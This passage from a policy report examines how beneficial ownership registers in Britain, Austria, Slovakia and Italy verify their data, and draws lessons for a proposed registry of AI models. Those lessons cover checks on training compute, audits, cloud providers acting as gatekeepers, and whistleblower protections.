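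Companies House also reported more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for beneficial owners. The corrections amount to about one for every 160 of the 12 million verified appointments. Most probably fixed slips such as misspelled names, and correcting a name does not show who owns the shares.

The approaching deadline also led companies to change their filings. In the week before the checks began, they filed 15,300 changes to their beneficial owners, 62 percent more than at the same time in 2024. In the following fortnight they filed 18,200, up 96 percent. Companies House thinks the checks prompted people to review their details. Some companies may instead have replaced a name that would fail the check with one that would pass, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how many changes were of each kind.

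Spotlight on Corruption obtained figures showing that 183,000 beneficial owners were in default in May 2026. It also found that Companies House had sent 983,000 non-compliance letters since November, almost one for every five companies on the register. Some companies may have received more than one letter, so the share of companies at fault could be lower.

In June 2026 the government had no timetable for extending the checks to limited partnerships, companies that act as directors, or the officers of companies named as controllers. For that last group, Gowling WLG describes a plan under which the controlling company would nominate one of its directors for verification. This would give officials a person to write to, but that person need not be an owner. Checks on the people who submit documents have been delayed until November 2026 at the earliest, according to Knights' *Companies House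 delays implementation of compulsory verification and registration*.

### Real people who may not be the owners

Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) describes the sole purpose of identity verification as proving that people are who they say they are. Companies House does not claim that the check proves ownership.

A case in Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* shows what an identity check can miss. Lemixton Solutions, a company with £100 of capital, had named a 71-year-old woman in Kent as its only director, shareholder and beneficial owner. Reporters asked her about millions of dollars in Uzbek state contracts that appeared to be missing from its accounts. A company-services firm run by her son replied that she was a nominee, that she had given a client power of attorney over the company, and that neither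 she nor the firm had known about the contracts. She resigned, and a later filing, backdated to 2018, stated that a trust owned the company. The person behind the trust remains unknown. A passport check in 2018 would have confirmed the woman's identity but would not have shown that she was a nominee.

The other case concerned New Life Global Networks, a surrogacy business that named a Georgian driver as the person who controlled it. When reporters approached him in the street, he said he did control the firm but could not answer questions then. Within a week, the firm filed a notice that he no longer controlled it.

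Identity theft is common in the bulk of the register. By March 2026 Companies House had redacted 77,900 incorporation documents to remove personal data used without consent. Identity checks should make that kind of abuse much harder. Finance Uncovered argues that disputes over declared owners are usually about who has control and seldom about stolen identities, which is fair for cases that attract journalists.

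Personal codes also help indirectly with nominees. Researchers who looked for people controlling hundreds of companies had to match names and dates of birth, which filers could vary or mistype. A personal code links all of one person's appointments, so a registrar can list everyone who claims to control more than, say, fifty companies and ask each for proof.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) goes further. It would fund Companies House to verify ownership data, check the companies named as controllers, and ban declarations that a company has no beneficial owner. The funding and checks would directly address the Lemixton problem. The ban would need a fallback for companies where nobody passes the threshold, such as FATF's rule of recording the senior manager.

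### Checking ownership in Austria and Slovakia

Austria checks ownership as well as identity. Its register covers about 400,000 companies, trusts and other bodies, and receives 15,000 to 20,000 reports a month. UNODC and Open Ownership's *Verification of beneficial ownership data in Austria, Germany and Slovakia* (2025) describes how a small staff handles that volume.

When a company files, the online form blocks most incomplete reports and checks owners who live in Austria against the central register of residents, so a company can report only people who exist, according to the European e-Justice Portal (2022). The OECD reports that the system then continuously reconciles its entries with the company and population registers, which helps the registrar notice changes that nobody has reported.

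For Austria's monthly reviews, a program picks a third of the cases at random and uses 30 risk indicators to help choose the rest. Two of the indicators flag ownership chains that run abroad or involve a high-risk country. Staff compare the chosen reports with identity documents and other databases. They can demand the trust deed or share certificate behind a claim, which the company is legally required to keep. Since 2020 the register has also stored the documents that companies and their advisers used to establish ownership, and staff inspect samples of them.

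Austria's results are good by the standards of ownership registers. By June 2025, 98.5 percent of the required reports had been filed, though that figure doesn't measure whether they were true. FATF gave Austria its top rating for effectiveness on beneficial ownership. But it also found that Austria brings few money-laundering cases and lacks the staff to investigate complex ones, so a sound register has not by itself led to many prosecutions.

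UNODC and Open Ownership conclude that team size does not determine whether verification works. Austria's team can stay small partly because the state already keeps a register of residents, which Britain and the United States do not have. Austrian staff still struggle with foreign owners. The residents' register cannot help with an owner in Singapore, so they have compiled a guide to other countries' registers, company types and proofs of ownership.

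Slovakia puts more of the work on professionals. Since 2017, a company that wants public contracts or subsidies has had to register its owners through a lawyer, notary, auditor, bank or tax adviser. This verifier must be independent, shares liability for errors, and publishes a document that sets out the chain of ownership and the reasoning behind it. The verifier repeats the check every year and before certain events, such as a payment of more than €1 million under a public contract. If a court has reasonable doubts about an entry, the burden of proof falls on the company, which is usually the only party that can get the foreign documents needed as evidence.

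In 2018 and 2019, only 40 contracts, worth €15.5 million, went to companies without registered owners, compared with about €29 billion in compliant contracts. The non-compliant share, about 0.05% by value, measures whether companies filed, as Austria's percentage does. Companies had a strong reason to file because they wanted the money.

Britain's registrar, Companies House, also aimed to begin comparing its records more broadly with those of other public and private bodies by the end of 2026, according to Knights.

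### Keeping entries correct

An entry that was true when filed can be false a month later. Registers deal with this through periodic checks, reports of changes, or links to other records. Austria requires companies to report a change within four weeks, compared with 14 days in Britain, and to verify their owners every year. Germany keeps earlier versions of each entry, so an investigator can see who was listed as the owner on the date of a suspicious payment.

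If a developer only has to confirm its facts on a schedule, and they change at a random moment, the entry is out of date for half the interval between confirmations on average. That is three months under the twice-yearly confirmations that McKernon and colleagues propose, and a year under New York's two-year renewal if nothing else prompts an update. New York also requires developers to refile after a material change, but it sets no deadline in days, so the registrar would find it hard to prove that a developer was late.

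For AI models, reporting certain events matters more than confirming a filing on a schedule. A registrar could require notice within 14 days when an owner's stake crosses 5 percent, when later training raises a model's compute by a set amount, or when a developer releases a model's weights or weakens its security. McKernon and colleagues point out that a developer might relax the security around a model, or open new kinds of access to it, years after release. A scheduled confirmation would then be a backstop for missed notices and give the registrar a fresh signed statement to hold the developer to.

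### A model filing, field by field

The table sets out the main fields a model register might hold, with the evidence that could confirm each of them.

| Field | Independent record | Who holds it | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company registration, tax number | Company registrar, tax authority | A typing error, a change of name, or the wrong company in a group |
| Owners | Share register, audited accounts, securities filings | The company, its auditor, a securities regulator | An unreported sale, a different definition of ownership, or a nominee |
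| Training compute | Invoices for chip time, electricity use, monitoring logs | Compute provider, power company, the developer | A different way of counting, an omitted run, or a false figure |
| Place of training | Hosting contract, invoices | Data-centre operator | A job that moved between sites, or an undisclosed site |
| Base model | The weights, the base developer's training records | The developer, the base model's developer | A forgotten parent or a concealed one |
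| Test results | A repeat of the test | The registrar or a government test body | Different prompts or tools, another version, or selective reporting |

The developer's identity is the easiest field to check. An official can look up the registration number in a few minutes, and mainly has to settle which company in a group did the training. To check ownership, the official can compare the filing with securities disclosures and with accounts that list large shareholders and lenders, after allowing for different reporting thresholds.

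Officials should get these records from whoever holds them, not from the developer. The third progress report from Companies House describes five British companies that filed false accounts, some of them forged, claiming turnover of up to £642 million. The accounts named auditors, as they should, but the auditors were reputable accountants who did not know they had been named. A telephone call to them would have exposed the false accounts.

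Some laws depend on where a model was trained. An invoice normally shows the region where a provider's chips ran, and the data-centre operator can confirm it. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside operator to confirm the location, so the registrar would have to rely on electricity records or a visit. A mismatch with the filing is often innocent, since a large run can be spread over several sites or move during an outage.

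The registrar can use a provenance test to check the base model when the developer has declared no parent or an implausible one.

Test results are hard to compare. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 80 of 200 questions on dangerous biology correctly, and a government laboratory repeats the test and gets 104. The scores are 40 and 52 percent, and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more about once in 60 tries, so the difference is probably real. But the developer may have tested an earlier version, or the laboratory may have given the model a search tool or several attempts at each question. A useful filing would therefore include the hash of the version tested, the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers provide results question by question where they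 can, which would let the laboratory see which questions the two runs differed on.

### Working out the compute

Training compute decides whether a model falls under the New York and California laws, so it needs the most careful check. The usual formula is:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data, exchanging results with one another and restarting after faults.

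Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The run would reach the American threshold of 10^26 at 25.7 percent utilisation. At 25 percent the total is 9.7 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and at 35 percent it is 1.4 × 10^26, well above it.

A compute provider's invoice can often confirm the number of chips and the dates. Utilisation usually appears only in the developer's own logs, so the model's legal status depends on a figure the developer holds. Electricity records are of limited help, because chips waiting for data still draw a good deal of power.

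A chip's speed also depends on the number format it uses. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The form should state which number format to use and whether to include runs that the developer abandoned or restarted. Otherwise, two honest developers could report the same work differently.

For example, Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 31 million H100 chip-hours and about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At full speed, those hours would have allowed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so utilisation was about 34 percent.

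The figure can also be calculated without using the chips. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of training data, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Meta's figure.

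The registry McKernon and colleagues propose would collect everything needed for both calculations. Suppose the developer with 50,000 chips claims 25 percent utilisation, but its filing also lists a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The second method gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which implies utilisation of about 31 percent. One of the entries must be wrong, and the registrar can ask which. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence, since the developer supplies all the inputs. The second method also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material, so the developer would have to report that separately.

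### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the training compute of published models from papers, hardware announcements and test scores. It grades each estimate by confidence, and even its best grade allows for an error of about a factor of three in either direction. If the estimate is 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26.

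That margin is Epoch's own judgement of its error. Nobody can check an estimate until the developer publishes the true figure, and in 2023 OpenAI withheld the compute used for GPT-4, so the accuracy of outside estimates for closed models remains largely untested. The uncertainty is much smaller when a developer publishes its chip-hours, as Meta did. An outsider who assumed utilisation of 25 to 50 percent would have estimated Llama 3.1's training compute at between 2.8 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25, a range that includes the true figure.

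Outside estimates can show that a model several times over the threshold is missing from the register, but they cannot show whether a model near the threshold belongs there. McKernon and colleagues would require a developer's compute figure to be within 10 percent of an independent assessment. If the developer used 50,000 chips at about 25 percent utilisation, the assessor would need to know utilisation to within 2.5 percentage points, which is possible only with access to the logs.

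The registrar could address this difficulty in two ways. One is to adopt Slovakia's rule and make a developer that reports a figure just below the threshold prove it, since the developer has the evidence. The other is to base the duty to notify on hardware. A law could require a short notice for any run that would exceed 10^26 operations at an assumed utilisation of 40 percent. The run in the example would reach 1.6 × 10^26 at that rate, so the developer would have to file a notice regardless of the figure in its logs. Some developers would file notices for models that turned out to be below the threshold, but a notice might take an hour to write, and a provider could confirm the chips and dates. New York's and California's definitions count operations actually used or intended, so this rule would need new legislation.

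The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations mostly avoids the problem, because the same run passes it at under 3 percent utilisation. No plausible reading of the logs would put the run below the threshold.

### Audits, inspections and automated flags

Audits and inspections are normal in other high-risk fields. McKernon and colleagues note that the US government inspects laboratories to confirm what they disclose about dangerous pathogens, and runs background checks on key staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly inspects manufacturers of products that contain radioactive material.

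In an audit of training compute, the auditor would compare the developer's logs with the provider's invoices and recalculate the total. Sampling would often be enough. If utilisation varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 randomly chosen hours give the average to within about two points. That is precise enough to distinguish 25 percent from 35, but not from 25.7, so in a close case the auditor would need the complete log.

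Inspectors would visit a site to see what documents cannot show, such as whether the chips in the filing are there, how many others are on site, and who can access the weights. Automated checks are cheapest and run on every filing. Useful ones include flagging implied utilisation below 20 or above 50 percent, a release date earlier than the end of training, a compute figure within 20 percent of a threshold, and a claim to have trained from scratch by a developer with no record of renting or owning enough chips.

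A rough budget for checking filings might assume that the register covers 30 developers with 150 models between them. It might also assume that an official works 220 days a year and costs $200,000 a year, including overheads.

| Task | Assumed work | Days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Upkeep and review of flags | 20 | $18,000 |
| Twice-yearly confirmations | Two hours per model each time | 75 | $68,000 |
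| Compute audits | One model per developer, 15 days each | 450 | $409,000 |
| Site inspections | Six visits, three people for five days | 90 | $82,000 |
| Repeat tests | Ten models, 30 days each | 300 | $273,000 |

The total is 935 days of work, which would take between four and five full-time officials and cost about $850,000. Travel and computing time for the tests would add to that, and people who can read training logs may earn several times the assumed salary. Even five times the $850,000 would be only about $4 million, compared with $216 million for the single training run in the earlier example, at $2 per chip-hour.

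Developers would face a burden too, mostly the staff time needed to retrieve logs and answer questions. They could reduce it by recording chip-hours, utilisation and token counts in a standard format during training, when this takes almost no effort. Reconstructing the figures a year later, after engineers have left and logs have expired, would take much longer.

With so few filers, the registrar can audit every developer every year. It can still choose at random which of a developer's models to audit, so the developer has to keep all its records in order.

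A small register has drawbacks as well. Austria derived its risk indicators partly from years of checking thousands of reports, and thirty developers will never supply enough cases to do the same. The registrar will have to base its flags on engineering limits, such as those on utilisation, and revise them as chips change. The same few officials will also deal with the same few companies year after year, and some will want jobs there. McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments run the registry themselves with as little outsourcing as possible. This avoids using auditors who depend on developers for fees, but some officials may still hope to be hired by the developers they audit. A registrar could rotate the staff who audit each developer and require a waiting period before they go to work for one.

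## Outside checks by banks, cloud providers and the public

Four or five officials could audit thirty developers every year, but they would mostly compare documents with one another. They would be unlikely to notice a model that nobody had filed or an owner missing from every document. People outside the registry may know about both. A bank sees who pays a company's bills, a compute provider knows who rented its chips, and an engineer may remember a training run that the company did not report.

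The law already requires gatekeepers, such as banks, lawyers and company-formation agents, to check their customers and report suspicions. The evidence on how well they do this is unusually strong, because a team of political scientists tested thousands of them with invented customers.

### Emails from invented customers

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries in 2010 and 2011. They posed as 21 consultants who wanted to set up a company to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs private. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. FATF's standard requires that officials can find the human being behind a company. Almost no registry recorded beneficial owners at the time, so the agent's files were usually the only place to look.

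The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the agent required a certified copy of a photo identity document, and as partly compliant if the agent accepted an ordinary copy. They counted a reply as non-compliant if the agent offered a company without asking for any document, because nobody could later trace the owner.

The researchers randomly chose which email each agent received. The control email came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Another came from a government procurement consultant in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. A third came from a consultant who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and was a citizen of a country that the researchers associated with terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the identification rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra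 for confidentiality. Because the emails were assigned at random, any difference in the agents' replies too large for chance must come from the wording of the email.

Forty-eight percent of the agents' replies fell short of the full standard, and 22 percent asked for no identity document. A customer would have had to write to about 12 agents, including those who never answered, to receive one offer of an untraceable company. In the American sample, 77 percent of emails got no answer, but 41.5 percent of the replies asked for no documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents asked for certified documents.

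Agents barely reacted to the risk of corruption. Outside the United States, 8.9 percent of the "Uzbek" emails, which signaled that risk, produced an offer without documents, compared with 8.7 percent of the control emails. The terrorism emails produced fewer such offers, at 5.4 percent.

Most of the agents who did not reply were silent for reasons other than suspicion of the customer. When the researchers wrote to them again under a new name and asked only whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent still did not answer. There is also some evidence that agents would have gone through with their offers. Sharman had earlier pursued 45 agents to the last step of forming a company, and none of them changed their requirements along the way.

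The researchers were surprised to find the most compliant agents in tax havens. A customer needed about 8 emails to get an untraceable company in a rich country, 12 in a developing country and 25 in a tax haven. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered one. Several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license agents at all. Regulation may not be the only reason, since small financial centres also have more to lose from a FATF blacklisting.

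The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers that required no documents rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two groups of agents differed, so the rise may mean little, but there was no visible improvement after a decade of stricter rules. The experiment measured only whether agents asked for documents, so it could not detect any benefit from the new ownership registers.

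### What a warning changes

The penalty emails are the most relevant to designing a gatekeeper's duties. Those sent to American agents mentioned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, as the enforcer, while those sent to agents elsewhere mentioned FATF. The table gives the share of emails that led to each outcome.

| Email | Company offered, no documents | Some identity document required | Refused | No reply |
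|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, control | 11.1% | 1.9% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| United States, IRS warning | 7.6% | 2.5% | 9.8% | 79.9% |
| Other countries, control | 8.7% | 35.3% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Other countries, FATF penalties | 7.6% | 35.2% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Other countries, extra payment | 6.0% | 31.8% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The IRS warning cut untraceable offers by about a third, a statistically significant drop. The FATF warning had no significant effect on them. One likely reason is that the IRS can audit an American agent, whereas FATF reviews countries and has no power over an individual firm.

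But the IRS warning mostly made agents less likely to reply, not more careful. The share that asked for identification stayed at about 2 percent, and among agents who replied, the share offering a company without documents fell only from 41 to 38 percent. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found something similar when they analysed 1,639 of the agents by type of country. In tax havens, the penalty email cut the share of agents who demanded certified documents from 40 to 24 percent, while the share who did not reply rose from 35 to 45 percent.

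These emails combined a warning with a hint that the customer wanted to avoid the rule, so a careful agent had good reason to ignore them. A regulator's letter would carry no such hint and might work better. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that mentioning international law to agents had no significant effect, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main problem.

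When the customer offered to pay a premium, demands for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, but offers without any documents did not rise.

### Banks and formation agents

Banks did little better in a later experiment. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the researchers formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. Some of the companies looked like fronts for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Neither the apparent risk nor the amount of money the customer offered had much effect on how the banks responded. Findley and colleagues suggest that this is because bank staff follow routines.

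FATF's peer reviewers judged banks more favourably. FATF examined 59 country reports closely and recorded whether each type of business reported suspicions in line with the country's risks. Banks did in 72 percent of the countries, securities firms in 43 percent and casinos in 36 percent. The figure was 10 percent for accountants and estate agents, and 6 percent for lawyers and company-service providers, which include formation agents.

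The two findings are compatible. A bank that asks every new customer the same questions may still notice an odd payment later, because it handles the customer's money every day and has software to search for patterns, whereas a formation agent may deal with a customer only once. The 72 percent is also a judgement by reviewers about a country's banks as a whole, not a measure of how many suspicious payments the banks missed.

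Supervision also differs. FATF's reviewers found that 60 percent of countries' financial supervisors understood the risks in their sector well, compared with 24 percent of those who supervise lawyers, agents and similar businesses. Only 3 percent of the second group largely focused their inspections on the riskiest firms. In Britain, the High Court closed three linked formation businesses that had helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 companies. According to the UK government's *Third report on the implementation and operation of Parts 1 to 3* (2026), the businesses had never registered with their supervisor and had carried out no anti-money-laundering checks. More than half of those companies have since faced action from Companies House.

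Formal legal duties are a poor predictor of how gatekeepers behave. Allred and colleagues compared their results with FATF's scores for national laws and found that the scores explained less than 4 percent of the variation in agents' behavior.

### Discrepancy reports

Since 10 January 2020, British law has required gatekeepers that have checked a customer to compare what they know with the register and report any discrepancies. Companies House (2022) describes an online form for these reports that takes up to ten minutes to complete. According to Vistra's *5th MLD, beneficial owners and Companies House discrepancies reporting* (2020), the reporter learns the outcome, but the company does not learn of the report.

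Gatekeepers filed about 61,000 discrepancy reports in the year to July 2022, according to Dun & Bradstreet's *Reporting Discrepancies in Beneficial Ownership Just Got Easier*. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells company data, obtained the figure through a freedom of information request. It says this is 0.1 percent of registered companies, but that percentage matches the monthly number of reports. With about five million companies on the register, the yearly total is roughly one report for every 80 companies. The figure does not show how many reports led to a correction or exposed a hidden owner.

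Most discrepancies are harmless slips, as ACAMS noted, and the government later narrowed the duty to report them. HSF Kramer's *Changes to discrepancy reporting requirements* (2023) explains that gatekeepers now have to report only material discrepancies. These are discrepancies of a listed type, such as a different name or date of birth, that could reasonably be linked to money laundering, terrorist financing or an attempt to conceal details of the business. The duty now also covers the owners of foreign companies that hold British land. Narrowing the duty saves the registrar from sorting through spelling mistakes, but a gatekeeper must now judge whether a wrong name is suspicious before reporting it, and a cautious or lazy one can decide that it is not.

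Some gatekeepers do not report even material discrepancies. ICAEW, an accountancy body that supervises its member firms, says in *Reporting discrepancies in the PSC register* that its inspectors found some firms that had failed to do so. In the European Union, the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027 will give gatekeepers 14 days to report a discrepancy.

To report a discrepancy, a gatekeeper also needs its own source of information. If a company gives the registrar and its bank the same nominee's name, the records match and nobody reports anything. The Kent woman who fronted for Lemixton Solutions could have passed this comparison for years. A bank adds information only when it looks at evidence the company did not prepare for it, such as who sends money into the account and who gives instructions about it.

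### Compute providers as gatekeepers

A compute provider is well placed to check a developer's registration. It measures the customer's usage for billing, so its records do not depend on what the developer tells the registrar. Like a bank, it also has ongoing dealings with the customer.

In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to check their customers as banks do. Providers would verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers. Most cloud customers would not notice the scheme, because few rent thousands of advanced chips at once.

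In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, including the beneficial owners, and make foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's purchase could result in a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. This reporting requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked before the department had finished the rule. An order Trump signed in January 2021 still provided a basis for the identity checks, but the department had not made those final either.

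A second proposal, in September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from developers and from anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. The cluster of 50,000 chips in the previous section would have been too small to report, even though it could pass the 10^26 threshold in 90 days. The developer would still have had to report the training run. This proposal also relied on powers that Biden's order had directed the department to use, and the department had not finished it when the order was revoked.

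California came close to adopting a broader duty that, unlike the federal rule, would have covered American customers. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of the largest clusters to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because he thought it focused more on the size of models than on their risks. Neither California's later law, SB 53, nor New York's RAISE Act includes this duty.

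The federal rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies is the main American law that makes cloud providers look closely at large customers. But its purpose is export control, and it gives a model registrar very little information.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows the number, type and location of the chips a customer rented, and how long the rental lasted. It can usually also measure the power the chips drew and the traffic between them, which helps to distinguish training a model from using a finished one. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data at regular intervals for weeks. Chips that answer customers' questions tend to send more traffic out of the data centre, and they are busier at some hours than others.

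A cloud provider usually cannot see what a model is learning or what it can do, because customers encrypt their data and contracts forbid providers to look at it. A provider that rents out whole machines may also be unable to read the utilisation figures it would need to work out the exact number of operations.

A provider also sees only its own part of a job that runs on several companies' chips. Suppose a developer rents 25,000 chips from each of two providers for 90 days. At 40 percent utilisation, each half comes to about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, but the total of 1.6 × 10^26 is above it. Providers can fix this by reporting at a much lower level, with the registrar adding up the reports. If providers had to report every customer who rented enough chips to perform 10^25 operations at full speed, each rental would be about 19 times the reporting level.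 Both reports would need to carry the same identifier for the customer's corporate group.

The registrar could then use discrepancy reports more effectively than Companies House does. After a developer files, the registrar would send each provider only the fields that concern it: the developer's name, the number and type of chips, the site and the dates. The provider would have 14 days to say whether its invoices matched these details to within 10 percent. It would not have to decide whether a difference was suspicious.

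This does not work for developers that own their chips, such as Google, Meta and xAI, which run their own large data centres. The registrar would need records from the chip manufacturer or the builder, neither of which monitors the developer's daily work.

Compute providers also have stronger conflicts of interest than most gatekeepers. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and rents it chips. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. A provider that filed a truthful but embarrassing report on one of these developers could lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own investment. Providers that train competing models are also tempted to report rivals too readily.

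Formation agents became less strict about documents when offered extra money, and a single AI developer can be worth billions of dollars a year to its cloud provider. Providers should therefore have little discretion over what they report. They should have to report every rental above the threshold, including those to their own affiliates, and face a penalty for missing one. They would also need legal protection from customers who sue for breach of confidence. Bank law offers a model in FATF's Recommendation 21, which protects firms that report suspicions in good faith and forbids them to warn the customer. In the 2022 stocktaking, 96 percent of countries had adopted the recommendation with at most minor shortcomings.

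The registrar could use the researchers' method to check the providers. Only a limited number of companies can rent out 10,000 advanced chips at once, so an official could pose as a customer to each of them once a year and record which questions the provider asked. This would take a few days' work and would show how a provider behaves when it does not know it is being checked.

### Employees and outside evaluators

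Some facts never appear in a provider's invoices, such as the deliberate omission of a parent model or a test result that managers decided not to file. Employees may be the only people who know them.

The Danske Bank case shows both the value of insiders and the limits of internal reporting. In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran a trading unit at the Danish bank's Estonian branch, warned managers about a British partnership that had told Companies House it was dormant while large sums moved through its account at the branch. Wilkinson had compared the public register with the bank's records, the kind of check that discrepancy reporting depends on. The bank was slow to act, and his warnings became public only in 2018, after journalists began investigating. About €200 billion passed through the branch's accounts for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. In 2022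 the bank pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

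The section's main gap is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs is more likely than a safety researcher to notice that the compute figure is wrong, but may have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects people who report a breach of any law. New York's act copied much of California's text but not this section, so employees there also depend on general labour law.

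Whistleblower protection is wider in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to the authorities without first telling the company. The Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for such reports in November 2025.

Outside evaluators know less than employees but can speak more freely. They test models before or after release, sometimes at the developer's request and sometimes for a government. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which most leading American developers have signed, expects signatories to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. The code makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. California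 and New York require the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but do not require them to use any.

An evaluator normally depends on the developer for access, and often for permission to publish. It sees the version the developer provides and may not know of others. A registrar should therefore not treat an evaluator's name in a filing as proof that the tests took place as described. The registrar can ask the evaluator directly which version it tested, when, and with how much access, and whether the developer's summary matches its own.

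### Who may read an ownership register

Open registers made possible most of the error studies described earlier. They have also revealed true facts that owners would rather have played down. In 2018 Transparency International's Slovak branch found that Slovakia's register of companies with public contracts still listed Andrej Babiš, the Czech prime minister, as a beneficial owner of Agrofert, the agricultural group he had put into two trusts in 2017. Agrofert received EU subsidies, and European Commission auditors later concluded that Babiš had a conflict of interest. Campaigners who followed Czech politics had more reason to read that entry than the Slovak officials who kept the register.

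The EU's Court of Justice restricted public access to beneficial ownership registers on 22 November 2022. The case came from Luxembourg, where the registrar had refused requests from a company and a beneficial owner to hide their details. The 2018 directive let anyone see an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality and size of holding. The court held that this seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, because an unlimited number of people could build up a picture of someone's wealth and investments, and could keep and pass on the data after downloading it.

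The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify interference with these rights, but found that access for everyone went further than strictly necessary. The Commission had defended general access partly because "legitimate interest", the test in an earlier directive, was hard to define. The court did not accept that as a reason to drop the test, and said that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their public websites within days, which for a time shut out the journalists.

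A 2024 directive implemented the ruling. Authorities have unrestricted access, and banks and other gatekeepers can consult the register when they check customers. Everyone else must show a legitimate interest, which the directive presumes for journalists, academics and civil society organisations whose work relates to money laundering. Registrars have 12 working days to answer a request.

Requiring people to request access deters idle searches, but it also discourages serious users. The British register of foreign landowners allows a rough comparison between open access and access on request. According to the UK government, people had searched its public entries more than four million times by the end of March 2026. Information about trusts is available only on application, and in the first seven months of that service the registrar received 27 applications and approved 8. The gap is partly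 due to lower demand, since the service was new and trust data interests fewer people. Even so, the low number of applications suggests that few journalists will apply just to find out whether there is a story.

People also can't search a register for patterns if they must request one company's entry at a time. Nobody could have found 31 people who each controlled more than 100 companies that way. A registrar that restricts access could let approved researchers analyze the whole database on a secure computer and publish their findings without the personal details.

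### Italy's suspended register

Italy suspended its register because of a dispute that was largely about who could read it. Firms that act as trustees and company-service providers, along with their trade bodies, challenged the system in court. In October 2024 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, suspended the register while the EU's Court of Justice considered its questions. A&O Shearman's *Beneficial ownership register* explains that the Council asked whether Italy could oblige fiduciary companies to register, which legal arrangements counted as similar to trusts, and whether public access was proportionate to the owners' right to data protection.

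The suspension shut out the police as well as the public. According to *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026), investigators and Italy's financial intelligence unit relied instead on the ordinary business register and on case-by-case requests to banks and foreign authorities. FATF's reviewers, who visited in June 2025, found that the register was useful but did not record voting rights or other forms of control, which investigators need to know when a nominee holds the shares.

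FATF's *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) rated Italy substantial on eight of the eleven outcomes, but only moderate on company ownership. The report praised Italy's work against the mafia and noted that the country had confiscated more than €7 billion during the review period. It also found that penalties for failing to file with the business register were few and usually too small to deter anyone. FATF told Italy to deal with the limits on access to ownership information within three years. EU law set an earlier deadline, July 2026, for member states to give authorities, gatekeepers and people with a legitimate interest access to their registers.

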